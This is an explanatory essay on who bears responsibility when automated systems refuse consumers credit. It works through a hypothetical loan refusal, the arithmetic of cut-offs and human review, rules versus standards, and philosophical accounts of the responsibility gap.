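# Who is responsible when humans write the rules and a machine decides about consumers

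## How a consumer decision is automated, and what responsibility means

In an automated consumer decision, a company's software applies preset criteria to data about a particular person. Banks use this software to approve or refuse loans and credit cards, insurers use it to sort applications and claims, and online platforms use it to close accounts. People choose the criteria, but often nobody looks at the individual file before the decision is sent. When a consumer is refused, especially wrongly, it is not obvious who made the decision or who is accountable for it.

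Automated decisions about consumers are older than today's AI. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a US bank regulator's handbook whose text dates from March 2007, already called automated underwriting "increasingly popular". In underwriting, a lender decides whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get a loan.

Several groups of people contribute to an automated decision about a consumer. A model developer builds the software that rates applicants. The deployer is the company that uses the software on its own customers or applicants, and the rule-setters are the people in a company who choose the criteria, cut-offs and exceptions. A reviewer, if there is one, looks at individual cases. These people may work for different companies. Upstart, a US firm, builds lending models that more than 100 banks and credit unions use, and it reports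 that over 90% of its loans involve no human intervention by Upstart. *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, published by PYMNTS, put the figure at 91% for the third quarter of 2025. Both figures count only loans made, so they don't show how many refused applicants had a person read their file.

### One application, from form to refusal

Suppose someone applies to an online lender late on a Sunday for a loan of 60,000 and receives a refusal a minute later. The credit rule in this example comes from *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026), a paper on adding AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) to existing business software.

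The lender's software first takes income and employment from the form and fetches a credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. AI agents now do some of this work too. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes one at the Canadian-American bank TD that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. The data can contain mistakes made outside the lender. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the same manual, some banks have not reported customers' credit limits to the bureaus, and a scoring model might then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the limit. The customer then appears to have borrowed up to the limit, which lowers the score.

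A model then assigns the applicant a number, called a score. In this rule, a higher score means a safer borrower, and the applicant gets 0.70.

Lenders apply policy rules in addition to the score. The FDIC manual notes that a bankruptcy on the credit report can count against an applicant separately from the score. The *Process Harness* paper includes a rule for a single person, applicant 4321, who is under a regulatory restriction and is to be rejected. No such rule applies to the Sunday applicant.

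Then the software sends applications that score above a cut-off to approval and the rest to rejection. The cut-off is 0.60, but it rises to 0.75 for loans over 50,000. The applicant fails at 60,000 but would have passed at 50,000. In *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, ordinary code handles the typical case, and the system calls a language model only when the score is missing or the higher cut-off applies. So here the model reads a sentence that a person wrote about large loans and picks the rejection path.

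A lender could have arranged for a person to step in at this point. Some banks set a referral band, a range of scores that they send to a person for review. If the lender had referred every application scoring between 0.65 and 0.80, someone would have opened this file on Monday. Insurers can do something similar without a score. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) tests a system that accepts, rejects or refers applications by comparing them with a written guidebook. It is meant to clear the easy cases and pass the nuanced or low-confidence ones to human underwriters. The people who set the rules therefore also decide whether a given applicant gets a human reviewer.

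Last, the software fills in a letter. A sample notice from Open Provenance gives the applicant's score as 256 against an acceptance threshold of 739, and offers a link to request human review. In the *Process Harness* design, the regulatory route produces a notice that cites compliance but leaves out the credit score, so somebody also decided in advance what a refused person would learn. The consumer's options are poor. *Consumer Law as a Tool to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists them as going ahead on the terms offered, aborting or restarting, or trying to get information or renegotiate. It notes that trying to get information or renegotiate is circular when there is no human on the other side.

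Everyone involved made their choices before the applicant opened the form. The developer might have trained the model in 2024. A credit committee adopted the 0.75 threshold in March, an engineer entered it in April, and the application arrived on a Sunday in June. Only the deployer acted that Sunday, through software.

### Written rules and learned models

The 0.75 threshold is a hand-written rule. A person set the condition and the result, so anyone who knows the score and the loan amount can work out the answer by hand. The score comes from a learned model. The developer supplies past cases and an outcome to predict, and a statistical procedure calculates how much each fact about a person should count. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) describes a matching distinction in computer science between "automated" decisions, which follow precise predefined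 steps, and "autonomous" ones, in which people set only the general objective and the machine determines how to reach it.

People who build a credit model choose much more than its general objective, and the FDIC chapter describes their choices in order. The developer first picks a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good ones, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Lenders define "bad" differently, but for mainstream customers it often includes payments 90 days or more late. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the developer has to make assumptions. The developer then cuts hundreds of candidate facts to a short list, removing those that predict nothing and those the law forbids, such as race. Statistical methods assign points to each answer only after these choices are made. The bank adds up an applicant's points and compares the score with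 a cut-off, which the bank sets even if someone else built the model.

A scorecard of this type is learned from data, but people can still read it because its points are listed in a table. More complex models have no such table, and even when a model is simple, the deployer may not get to see its table. Vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas or assumptions with the bank that buys the model. The FDIC still holds the bank's management ultimately responsible for ensuring that someone has tested the model properly.

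Someone who writes a rule knows in advance exactly which combinations of facts will lead to refusal. Someone who instead sets a cut-off on a learned score knows roughly how many people will fall below it, but may have little idea who they will be or why.

Language models blur the line because they can apply a written rule without anyone programming it. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank in which a language model extracts rules from the bank's 90-paragraph lending policy and checks loan files against them. In each of five runs, the model extracted 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in every run. Voboril kept the 36 that appeared in at least three runs and tested them on 11 real loan files, where the system correctly flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that staff already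 knew about. It missed one of the other two because it could not tell whether certain borrower promises belonged to the new loan or to an old one.

The tool only assists human staff with corporate lending, so this is not a case of a machine refusing a consumer. But it shows that the rule a machine applies can differ from the rule people wrote, even when people wrote every word of the policy. Voboril's design partly addresses this by letting experts inspect and correct the extracted rules before anyone uses them.

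### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the Sunday applicant was refused by mistake because another bank failed to report a credit limit. A complete report would have produced a score of 0.78, and the refusal cost the applicant a deposit on a flat. Asking who is responsible can then mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classic list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causing an outcome, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For a refused consumer, the duties that matter most are to explain the decision and to correct it.

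One sense of being responsible is **having caused the outcome**, which is easily met. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. By that test, the bank that left out the limit, the developer who let the highest balance stand in for it, the committee that chose 0.75 and the lender that ran the system are all causes. Software can be a cause too, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

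**Deserving blame** takes more. The person must have been a cause, had a real choice, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. A committee probably doesn't deserve blame if it set 0.75 on sound loss data and had no reason to suspect gaps in the credit reports, but it probably does if it knew that missing limits were lowering scores and still provided no referral band. If nobody in the chain meets all the conditions, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

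**Owing compensation.** In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. The applicant could lose on any of these. The party to blame may also differ from the party that owes compensation, since an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which uses the same taxonomy, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. This disagreement hardly matters for a lender that runs the system itself, but it could matter for a parent company or a partner bank.

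**Having to explain and correct.** Yeung's *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies* (2018), a draft for the Council of Europe, adopts a definition of accountability that requires a person to explain and justify their decisions against some standard, "and then to make amends for any fault or error". A company can owe the explanation even when it did nothing wrong in refusing a consumer. In a 2023 German case summarised by Enforcement Tracker, Deutsche Kreditbank automatically rejected a credit card applicant who had a good credit history and a high income, and who then asked for the reasons. According to the official notice, *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, the bank was fined €300,000 for refusing to provide comprehensible information about the rejection. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's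 €492,000* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine against a company that gave insufficient reasons to card applicants with good credit whom an algorithm had turned down. The authorities did not need to show in either case that the applicants should have had the card.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers usually describe human involvement in automated decisions in terms of a loop. A human in the loop takes part in each decision, and a human on the loop watches the system run and can step in. "Over the loop" is a less precise term for people who set the limits of the whole system and do not follow individual cases. Writers use these phrases inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing them with the causal question of whether the process could produce its output without a given person.

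If the process could not produce a decision without a person, that person is in the loop and their involvement is constitutive, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or change the result, their involvement is corrective, like a switch. The difference can be very small in practice. A system that acts once a human approves has a gate, while one that gives a human thirty seconds to object and then acts has a switch. An employee's involvement is constitutive if they must sign every refusal, however routine the signature, while a supervisor's is corrective if they may pull a file from the queue. Constitutive involvement does not guarantee good oversight. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without real judgment is in the loop but oversees nothing.

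Corrective involvement also varies in its timing. A supervisor watching live can still help someone who applies on Sunday, while an auditor who reads the logs on Friday can only help later applicants. Rule-setters come closest to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, where a person sets constraints before the system operates. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency faster than the driver could react, but whose sensitivity the driver can adjust beforehand. To count, the choice must concern a live process in a specific setting, and the person must be able to revise it in light of the results. A choice that nobody can revise is part of the system's design. A credit committee that revisits its threshold every quarter qualifies as involved.

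Baum and Laux hold that anticipatory involvement affects the decision process and never the individual decision. On that view, the committee shaped the conditions for the refusal but did not make it. One reason to hesitate, which they acknowledge, is that the classification depends on where the process begins. If it begins when the applicant submits the form, the committee is outside it. But according to the FDIC manual, management launches the underwriting process when it settles its strategic plan and then its credit criteria. If the process begins there, no decision can be reached without the committee's contribution, so that contribution looks constitutive.

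The other reason is the rule itself. Once the committee had set a minimum score of 0.75 for loans above 50,000, anyone with a score of 0.70 who asked for 60,000 would be refused. The committee had never heard of the applicant, but its rule left nothing for anyone to decide on Sunday night. With a written rule like this, shaping the process is almost the same as deciding the case. The difference is greater when the score is learned, because the committee could not have said whom its threshold would exclude.

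If writing a rule counts as making the decisions that follow from it, people make every refusal, however fast the software runs. Otherwise, people cause the refusals but no person makes them. That matters legally in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits, in its Article 22, which significant decisions about people an organisation may leave entirely to software.

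## What the people who write the rules decide in advance

The Sunday applicant fell short of a cut-off that a credit committee had adopted months before. A lender that knows roughly what it earns on a good loan and loses on a bad one can calculate where to set the cut-off instead of choosing it arbitrarily. From the same calculation, it can work out how many reliable borrowers it should expect to turn away.

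### Where a cut-off comes from

Call the lender's profit on a repaid loan m, its loss on a default L, and the applicant's probability of default p. The expected profit from lending is then (1 − p) × m − p × L. A refusal earns nothing and loses nothing, so the loan is worth making whenever that expression is above zero, which rearranges to:

p < m / (m + L)

If the lender earns €300 on a repaid loan and loses €2,700 on a default, the cut-off is 300 / 3,000, or 10%. (The number here is a risk, so low is good, whereas in the Sunday example a high score was good.)

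Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version from a table of four outcomes, which combine the lender's choice to approve or refuse with whether the applicant would repay or default. Elkan recommends measuring all four against the lender's position before the decision. By that measure, a refusal is worth the same to the lender whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The table leaves out the effects of a refusal on the applicant, such as losing the deposit on a flat, unless someone adds them.

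Anyone who knows a lender's cut-off can also use the formula in reverse to work out how costly the lender considers a default compared with refusing a good payer. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) does this for 620, a common cut-off on the FICO credit score used in the United States. In data from 2003, that score corresponded to a non-default rate of 82%. A lender that breaks even at that score treats a default as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as refusing a good payer. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) uses a ratio of four, which gives a cut-off at a 20% risk of default. The invented lender's ratio is nine, so it is much stricter than either.

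Setting the interest rate is another way of deciding which applicants are too risky. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simplified bank that earns the interest if a loan is repaid and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. The size of the loan cancels out, so the highest default risk the bank can accept without expecting to lose money depends only on the interest rate. It is about 9% if the bank charges 10% interest and 20% if it charges 25%.

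In that model, the bank has money for every profitable applicant. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes instead that when a lender refuses a customer, it lends the money to someone else of average risk. Refusing a customer then has a value, and the cut-off gets tighter if the average customer is profitable. The lender may refuse someone it expects to profit from, because it expects to make more on the next person.

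### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender with the 10% cut-off, and suppose its model estimates their risks perfectly. All the figures are invented.

| Applicants | Default risk | Would repay | Would default | Lender's result if it accepts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4% | 5,760 | 240 | €1,080,000 |
| 2,000 | 8% | 1,840 | 160 | €120,000 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 880 | 120 | −€60,000 |
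| 1,000 | 30% | 700 | 300 | −€600,000 |

The lender accepts the first two groups and makes €1.2 million. It refuses the other 2,000 people, of whom 1,580 would have repaid, even though the data are clean, the model is accurate and the software works. Each person refused in the 12% group had an 88% chance of repaying. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can rationally block a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

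Admitting the 12% group would bring in 880 good payers at a cost of €60,000, or about €68 each. This is perhaps the most useful number in the example, because it turns a technical setting into a question a committee can discuss. A lender can build its answer into the formula. In the card example, Elkan enters a $20 cost for refusing a legitimate payment, because the refusal annoys the customer. If this lender counted a cost of €69 for every good payer it refused, its cut-off would rise to just over 12% and the whole group would get loans. For the 30% group, the cost is about €857 per good payer, which few lenders would pay.

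Applicants also have a break-even point, which can differ from the lender's. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* models a repaid loan as adding 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default as subtracting 150. On those figures, a loan raises a borrower's expected score as long as the default risk is below a third. The 30% group would gain 7.5 points on average, and the 12% group would gain 48. A credit score is a poor measure of how someone's life is going, and 300 defaults in a group of 1,000 is a lot of people in trouble. Still, borrowing can benefit applicants whose default risk is above 10%, the point at which lending stops being profitable.

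### The price of a second look

The lender could instead put the 12% group in a referral band. Say a review costs €20 a file, and the reviewer approves 70% of the good payers and 40% of the defaulters. (Those rates are invented too, and real reviewers may do much better or worse.) The reviewer then approves 616 people who repay, which earns €184,800, and 48 who default, which loses €129,600. After €20,000 in review costs, the lender is €35,200 better off than if it had refused everyone.

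This lender makes more money with a reviewer than without one, and 616 good payers get loans. If it has no reviewer, somebody either decided not to have one or never did the calculation. But if a review costs more than €55.20 a file, it loses money, and a lender that cares only about profit will refuse the whole group without reading their files.

The most profitable policy can also hurt applicants. If the reviewer is equally accurate at every level of risk, referral is more profitable than automatic refusal for risks up to about 14.7%, and more profitable than automatic acceptance for risks above about 6.4%. The range where referral is most profitable therefore includes the 8% group, whom the software would have accepted. Sending them to the reviewer earns the lender another €53,600, but the human reviewer refuses 552 good payers in that group. The 30% group falls outside the range, because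 reviewing those files would lose €197,000.

### The choices behind the number

The formula takes p as given, but people also shape p. Besides setting the cut-off, each bank chooses which models to use and where in the process to use their scores, as the FDIC notes. Several less visible choices can matter just as much.

One is the **target variable**, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Botha, Beyers and de Villiers (2019), in *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios*, find little objective evidence for the common practice of defining default as 90 days late. They propose choosing the definition that minimises the lender's losses, although in their simulations such a minimum existed only for some kinds of portfolio. The definition matters to applicants because a borrower who habitually pays two months late and then catches up is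 a good payer under a 90-day definition and a defaulter under a 60-day one. A model trained on the stricter definition will assign a higher risk to everyone who resembles that borrower. The lender should then also lower L, since many of these "defaults" end in full repayment; otherwise it will refuse too many people.

Rule-setters also choose the **training data**. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) models a mortgage lender that cannot observe a borrower's true risk. The lender estimates it from signals and approves the borrower if the estimate is low enough. When the signals are weak, a sensible lender relies more on what it knows about similar people. Suppose similar people default 12% of the time, while an applicant's own record points to 6%. A lender that gives the record 90% of the weight arrives at 6.6% and approves. If the file is thin and the record gets only 20% of the weight, the estimate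 is 10.8%, and the lender refuses the same person. Rule-setters can't supply history that a borrower doesn't have, but they do decide which records the lender will look at.

When a file has a **missing value**, somebody has to decide whether the software should treat it as average, assume the worst, reject the application or send it to a person. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Dutch child benefit agency made this choice. In 2014 its computer decided 77% of cases. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international side and the database lacked the necessary data. In some of the international cases, which could involve a child born abroad, turning a valid reading of the law into code was too complicated or expensive.

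**Knock-out criteria** end an application whatever the rest of the file contains. Some are unlawful, and even a lawful one can be unnecessary. Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, had long required a minimum credit score of 620 before its software, Desktop Underwriter, would assess a borrower's risk. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* quotes the company's notice removing the minimum for new loan files created from 16 November 2025. The software now applies its own risk threshold. Fannie Mae explains in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that the old requirement "does not affect our ability to assess credit risk". A borrower with a score of 610 was automatically ineligible before the change and can now be assessed, even if their finances are the same. The assessment could still go against them, and it determines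 only whether Fannie Mae will buy the loan.

Rule-setters also have to write down the exceptions. A loan officer who knows the rule about large loans might waive it for an applicant who offers a house as security. Software will waive it only if a rule-setter anticipated that case and wrote an exception for it.

Finally, somebody decides what the lender will **monitor**. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) tells bank examiners to check how management periodically reviews its underwriting standards and whether those standards still suit the lending environment. Most lenders can easily spot the 400 defaults among the 8,000 accepted applicants, because they appear in the accounts. We know about the 1,580 good payers among the refused only because this example is invented. A real lender doesn't see whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could use a far too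 strict cut-off for years without noticing. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of people just above the cut-off, at an expected cost of €6,000 for 100 people from the 12% group. Not running that test is also a choice, though lenders probably seldom think of it as one.

### Rules and standards

A lender could avoid most of these choices by telling its staff to "lend to people who can comfortably repay" and leaving the rest to them. Legal theorists call an instruction like that a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a standard from a rule, whose content is settled before anyone acts. A standard gets much of its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what happened. A rule usually costs more to create than a standard but less to apply.

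Much of the appeal of automation is that the cost of writing a rule hardly grows with the number of applicants. Reviewing all 10,000 files by hand at €20 each would cost €200,000, and the lender would have to pay that again for the next 10,000.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to adjust their conduct to a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to them. If the lender had published its rule, the Sunday applicant could have asked for 50,000 instead of 60,000 and been approved. Lenders may have reasons to keep a cut-off secret, since some applicants would game it. But a secret rule still saves the lender effort, as a published one would, while leaving the applicant no better informed than under a standard.

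A learned model with hundreds of inputs is still a rule under Kaplow's distinction, because its content is settled before the application arrives. It might seem closer to a standard because nobody can recite what it requires, but Kaplow separates how complex a law is from when it gets its content.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) explains why a fixed rule must sometimes give the wrong answer. It treats a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. For example, the minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for "only responsible people should drive". It is over-inclusive because it keeps responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets irresponsible adults drive. If the purpose of the 10% cut-off is to lend only to people who will repay, the cut-off is over-inclusive because it refuses 1,580 good payers, and under-inclusive because it accepts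 400 defaulters.

People can use such a generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it defeats its purpose, as a restaurant might admit a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign. Or they can follow it even when it defeats its purpose, and Schauer thinks it really functions as a rule only when they do. Software with no instruction to look further always follows the rule. Schauer suggests that judges often follow a rule after quickly checking for any strong reason not to. An automated lender makes that check only if someone has built in a referral band or an exception.

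Rules can still be a good idea. Schauer argues that people who are free to depart from a rule make mistakes of their own, and that a procedure producing six errors in a thousand is better than one producing ten, even if the six look silly. The comparison must also account for how much harm each error does. In the 12% group, automatic refusal gets 880 people wrong, the reviewer gets 312 wrong (264 good payers refused and 48 defaulters approved), and accepting everybody gets 120 wrong. Accepting everybody produces the fewest errors but is the worst of the three for the lender's finances. Nobody can tell whether the rule beats the reviewer until someone decides how much each kind of error matters, and in practice the rule-setter usually makes that decision.

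### Where the discretion goes

Schauer also claims that rules allocate power. A police officer who may ticket drivers only above a set speed can measure speeds but can't decide what speed is too fast. Automation carries this further, as in the well-documented case of Dutch student grants.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe the enormous leeway officials once had in awarding student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept what the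 computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Later, students entered the data themselves.

This removed much of the arbitrary treatment, since the software had no information about who had come by car. But Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into decision trees. They had to choose definitions and decide what vague terms meant. In one case, they built one reading of the travel-expense rules into the student finance system, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A misreading in the software can affect every student it covers, rather than only those whose cases a single official handles.

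Bovens and Zouridis also found that the new system could be too rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a speeding fine reduced. Under the automated system, the law no longer allowed a reduction. Bovens and Zouridis suggest hardship clauses for cases that the rules don't fit, a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request, and public access to the decision trees.

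Some research challenges the claim that discretion moved. Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that operational staff in such agencies kept room for interpretation and that IT concealed it. For instance, staff can adjust what they enter to get the outcome they want. Both accounts may be right about different systems. Staff who enter the facts keep some influence, but the Sunday applicant filled in the form alone, so no employee could adjust the entries. Even when staff handle cases, the system may select which ones. At the Dutch tax authority, computers decided roughly 90% of 11 million returns, and preset fraud-risk rules selected the rest for officials.

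The Dutch agencies' designers were translating laws that a parliament had passed, whereas a bank writes both its lending policy and the software's version of it, or buys part of it from a vendor. Within the bank, discretion then moves from branch staff to a credit committee and the people who carry out its wishes, though formal authority may not move. Zouridis and colleagues note that ministers and top managers still had to approve the engineers' proposals, although engineers who never saw an individual case had wide freedom in what to propose.

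People can approve a system without knowing what is in it. In both of the agencies that Zouridis and colleagues examined, programmers had added to the software for years, and even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Mistakes were also hard to undo. When an agency withdrew a decision stored as a code, staff sometimes could not delete the code and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

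## Whether rule-setters are morally responsible for individual outcomes

The lender with the 10% cut-off can expect to refuse 1,580 people who would have repaid, though it can't tell which applicants they are. Whether its credit committee is morally responsible for any one of those refusals depends on what moral responsibility requires. Philosophers usually give two conditions, which Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes as control and knowledge: a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can choose freely among suitable alternatives.

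### Control and knowledge

Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies the control and knowledge conditions to a loan application. Goetze reasons that if the software decides without anyone's approval, no person controls the decision, and if nobody can predict exactly how it will decide, nobody has the necessary knowledge.

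Defining control as approving each case seems too narrow. Someone who sets a sprinkler to run at six controls whether the lawn is wet at seven, even if they are asleep when it runs. The committee that required a score of 0.75 for large loans had more control over the Sunday refusal than a branch clerk would have had, because a clerk could not have changed the threshold. The committee has less control when the score is learned, because it sets the threshold but does not decide how the model ranks people.

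Whether the committee knew enough to be responsible is a harder question. Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical foresight doesn't help with responsibility, because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That may be right for elevators, whose maker wants no failures at all. The committee is more like an airline that sells 190 tickets for 180 seats. The airline can estimate how many passengers it will turn away in a year but not which ones, and nobody at the gate would accept "we didn't know it would be you" as an excuse. Likewise, the committee knew that its cut-off would exclude good payers, and not knowing their names doesn't excuse it.

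But this covers only the errors the committee expected. Suppose again that the Sunday applicant's score was too low because another bank had failed to report a credit limit. If the committee had never heard of this problem, we can learn little about its responsibility for the error from its estimate of ordinary errors. The estimate also doesn't help much if a model turns out to give lower scores to people who are paid weekly, when nobody designed it to. Matthias is mainly concerned with this last kind of surprise.

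### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Operators answer for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement, for these reasons:

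1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does unless they have enough control over it.
2. Programmers lose control by degrees as their methods advance. They write every line of an ordinary program, but they only train a neural network, and nobody can directly read what it has stored.
3. If a machine keeps learning in use, its surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, and the programmer can't predict their influence.
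4. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes on the job.
5. People often can't supervise it, because it is too fast or has better information than they do, or because supervision costs too much.
6. Society can't do without these machines, since simpler programs can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody can justly take responsibility for a growing class of machine actions. In one example, an elevator that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

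The argument doesn't cover fixed rules, as Matthias more or less says. He writes that the author of an ordinary program "can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour of the machine". The 0.75 threshold is a fixed rule. Even when a system has so many explicit rules that its programmer can't follow the order in which it applies them, people can still inspect and correct the rules.

A credit scorecard is an in-between case. Its points are learned, but they stay fixed until someone approves a new version, so using it involves no experiments on live applicants. A neural network that a lender trains once and then freezes is much harder to interpret, and the programmer does lose control during training. But the lender can still test it on old applications first and see whom it refuses. Only a model that keeps adjusting itself without anyone approving the changes fully fits Matthias's description.

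Two of the premises look weak for any lending model. Matthias assumes that supervision is often impossible or too expensive, but in the invented example the lender profited from spending €20 on human review of a borderline file. He also assumes that we can't do without learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, one of his cases, but banks can lend with scorecards that people can read. A lender that picks an opaque model because it is slightly more accurate has deliberately given up some control, through a choice it fully controlled.

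Matthias's closest example to a loan refusal is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but did much less to prevent false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial and emotional trouble. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. It seems more natural to say that the programmer is responsible for the false alarms but has a good justification for them. Most lenders can't offer as good a justification, because a patient who gets a false alarm benefited from the caution that caused it, while a refused borrower gets nothing from the lender's caution.

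### Replies to the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents Tigard's argument as two cases: if we can trace a machine's action to people, they are responsible for it, and if we can't, it wouldn't be fitting to blame anyone, so demanding a culprit is a mistake and there is no gap.

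The argument about untraceable actions is too hasty. Kiener points out in *AI and Responsibility* that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but that isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. When a company's software turns people down by mistake, they do want someone to be responsible, and proving that no one is culpable doesn't remove that need.

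Tigard is more convincing in treating the problem as ordinary. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees that people often lack knowledge and control in everyday life and hold one another responsible anyway. A human loan officer can't tell which applicants will repay either. *Find the Gap* adds that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible, a justification it finds missing in Tigard. On that view, it makes sense to question a committee about the good payers it refused, even though it couldn't have identified them, because it could set a better rule when it meets again next quarter.

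Another reply is that even if nobody has control at the moment of harm, someone may be responsible because they had control earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. In a related argument, Porter's doctoral thesis on autonomous systems traces responsibility for unforeseen harms to the humans who delegated to the system.

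Tracing responsibility for an automated refusal leads back to the meeting where the committee adopted its rule, and depends on what the committee knew or should have known then. The committee knew that a strict cut-off turns away good payers, so responsibility for those refusals is easy to trace. Responsibility for the refusal caused by a missing credit limit traces back only if the committee had reason to ask how the model handles incomplete reports. A US bank would struggle to claim it didn't know about this problem, since the FDIC describes it in its manual.

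The comparison with drunk driving can mislead, because drinking before driving is wrong even if you hit no one, while setting a cut-off is a normal part of lending. So if a refusal can be traced to the committee, the committee is responsible for it but not necessarily to blame.

One can also hold the company responsible as a group. The developer may have left, the committee may have new members, and the engineer may only have typed in what the committee decided, but the lender still exists. It has procedures for making decisions and can change them in response to criticism, which is roughly why some philosophers treat organisations as agents. Danaher reports that Christian List has extended the idea to AI, suggesting that some systems resemble group agents closely enough to bear a certain form of responsibility. Holding a scoring model responsible wouldn't help a refused applicant much, because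 the model can't pay compensation or reopen a file, as the lender can. But the lender's responsibility shouldn't excuse individuals who ignored a warning.

### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government: when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. Yeung finds the same problem in AI, where contributors include several organisations, and users as well as developers. Goetze worries that contributions can be so diffuse that each person bears only a small percentage of the responsibility.

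Kiener rejects dividing responsibility into percentages. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible, and argues that a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people contribute. On this view, the other bank's failure to report the limit doesn't excuse the committee that set the higher cut-off. Kiener holds that everyone who contributed to such a harm and had a duty to guard against it must answer for it, although some may have a stronger obligation to do so than others.

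Kiener's account gives an odd result when either of two faulty rules would have been enough to refuse an applicant. Suppose one rule refuses the applicant for a low score and the other for a bankruptcy that belongs to someone with the same name. If both rules operate together, Kiener holds both rule-writers answerable, but he excuses whoever wrote a backup rule that never comes into play. So if the software stops at the first failed test, only one rule-writer owes the applicant an answer, and an engineer could change which one by swapping two lines of code. That is hard to accept, because both allowed into use a rule that would have wrongly refused this person, and it seems reasonable to question both.

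Kiener admits that having so many responsible people is a problem, because nobody has the means to question all of them and picking one out looks arbitrary. He suggests that a suitable party can take responsibility by declaring that it does, which permits others to hold it answerable. The lender is the obvious candidate, because the applicant dealt with it and may not know that a developer or another bank was involved.

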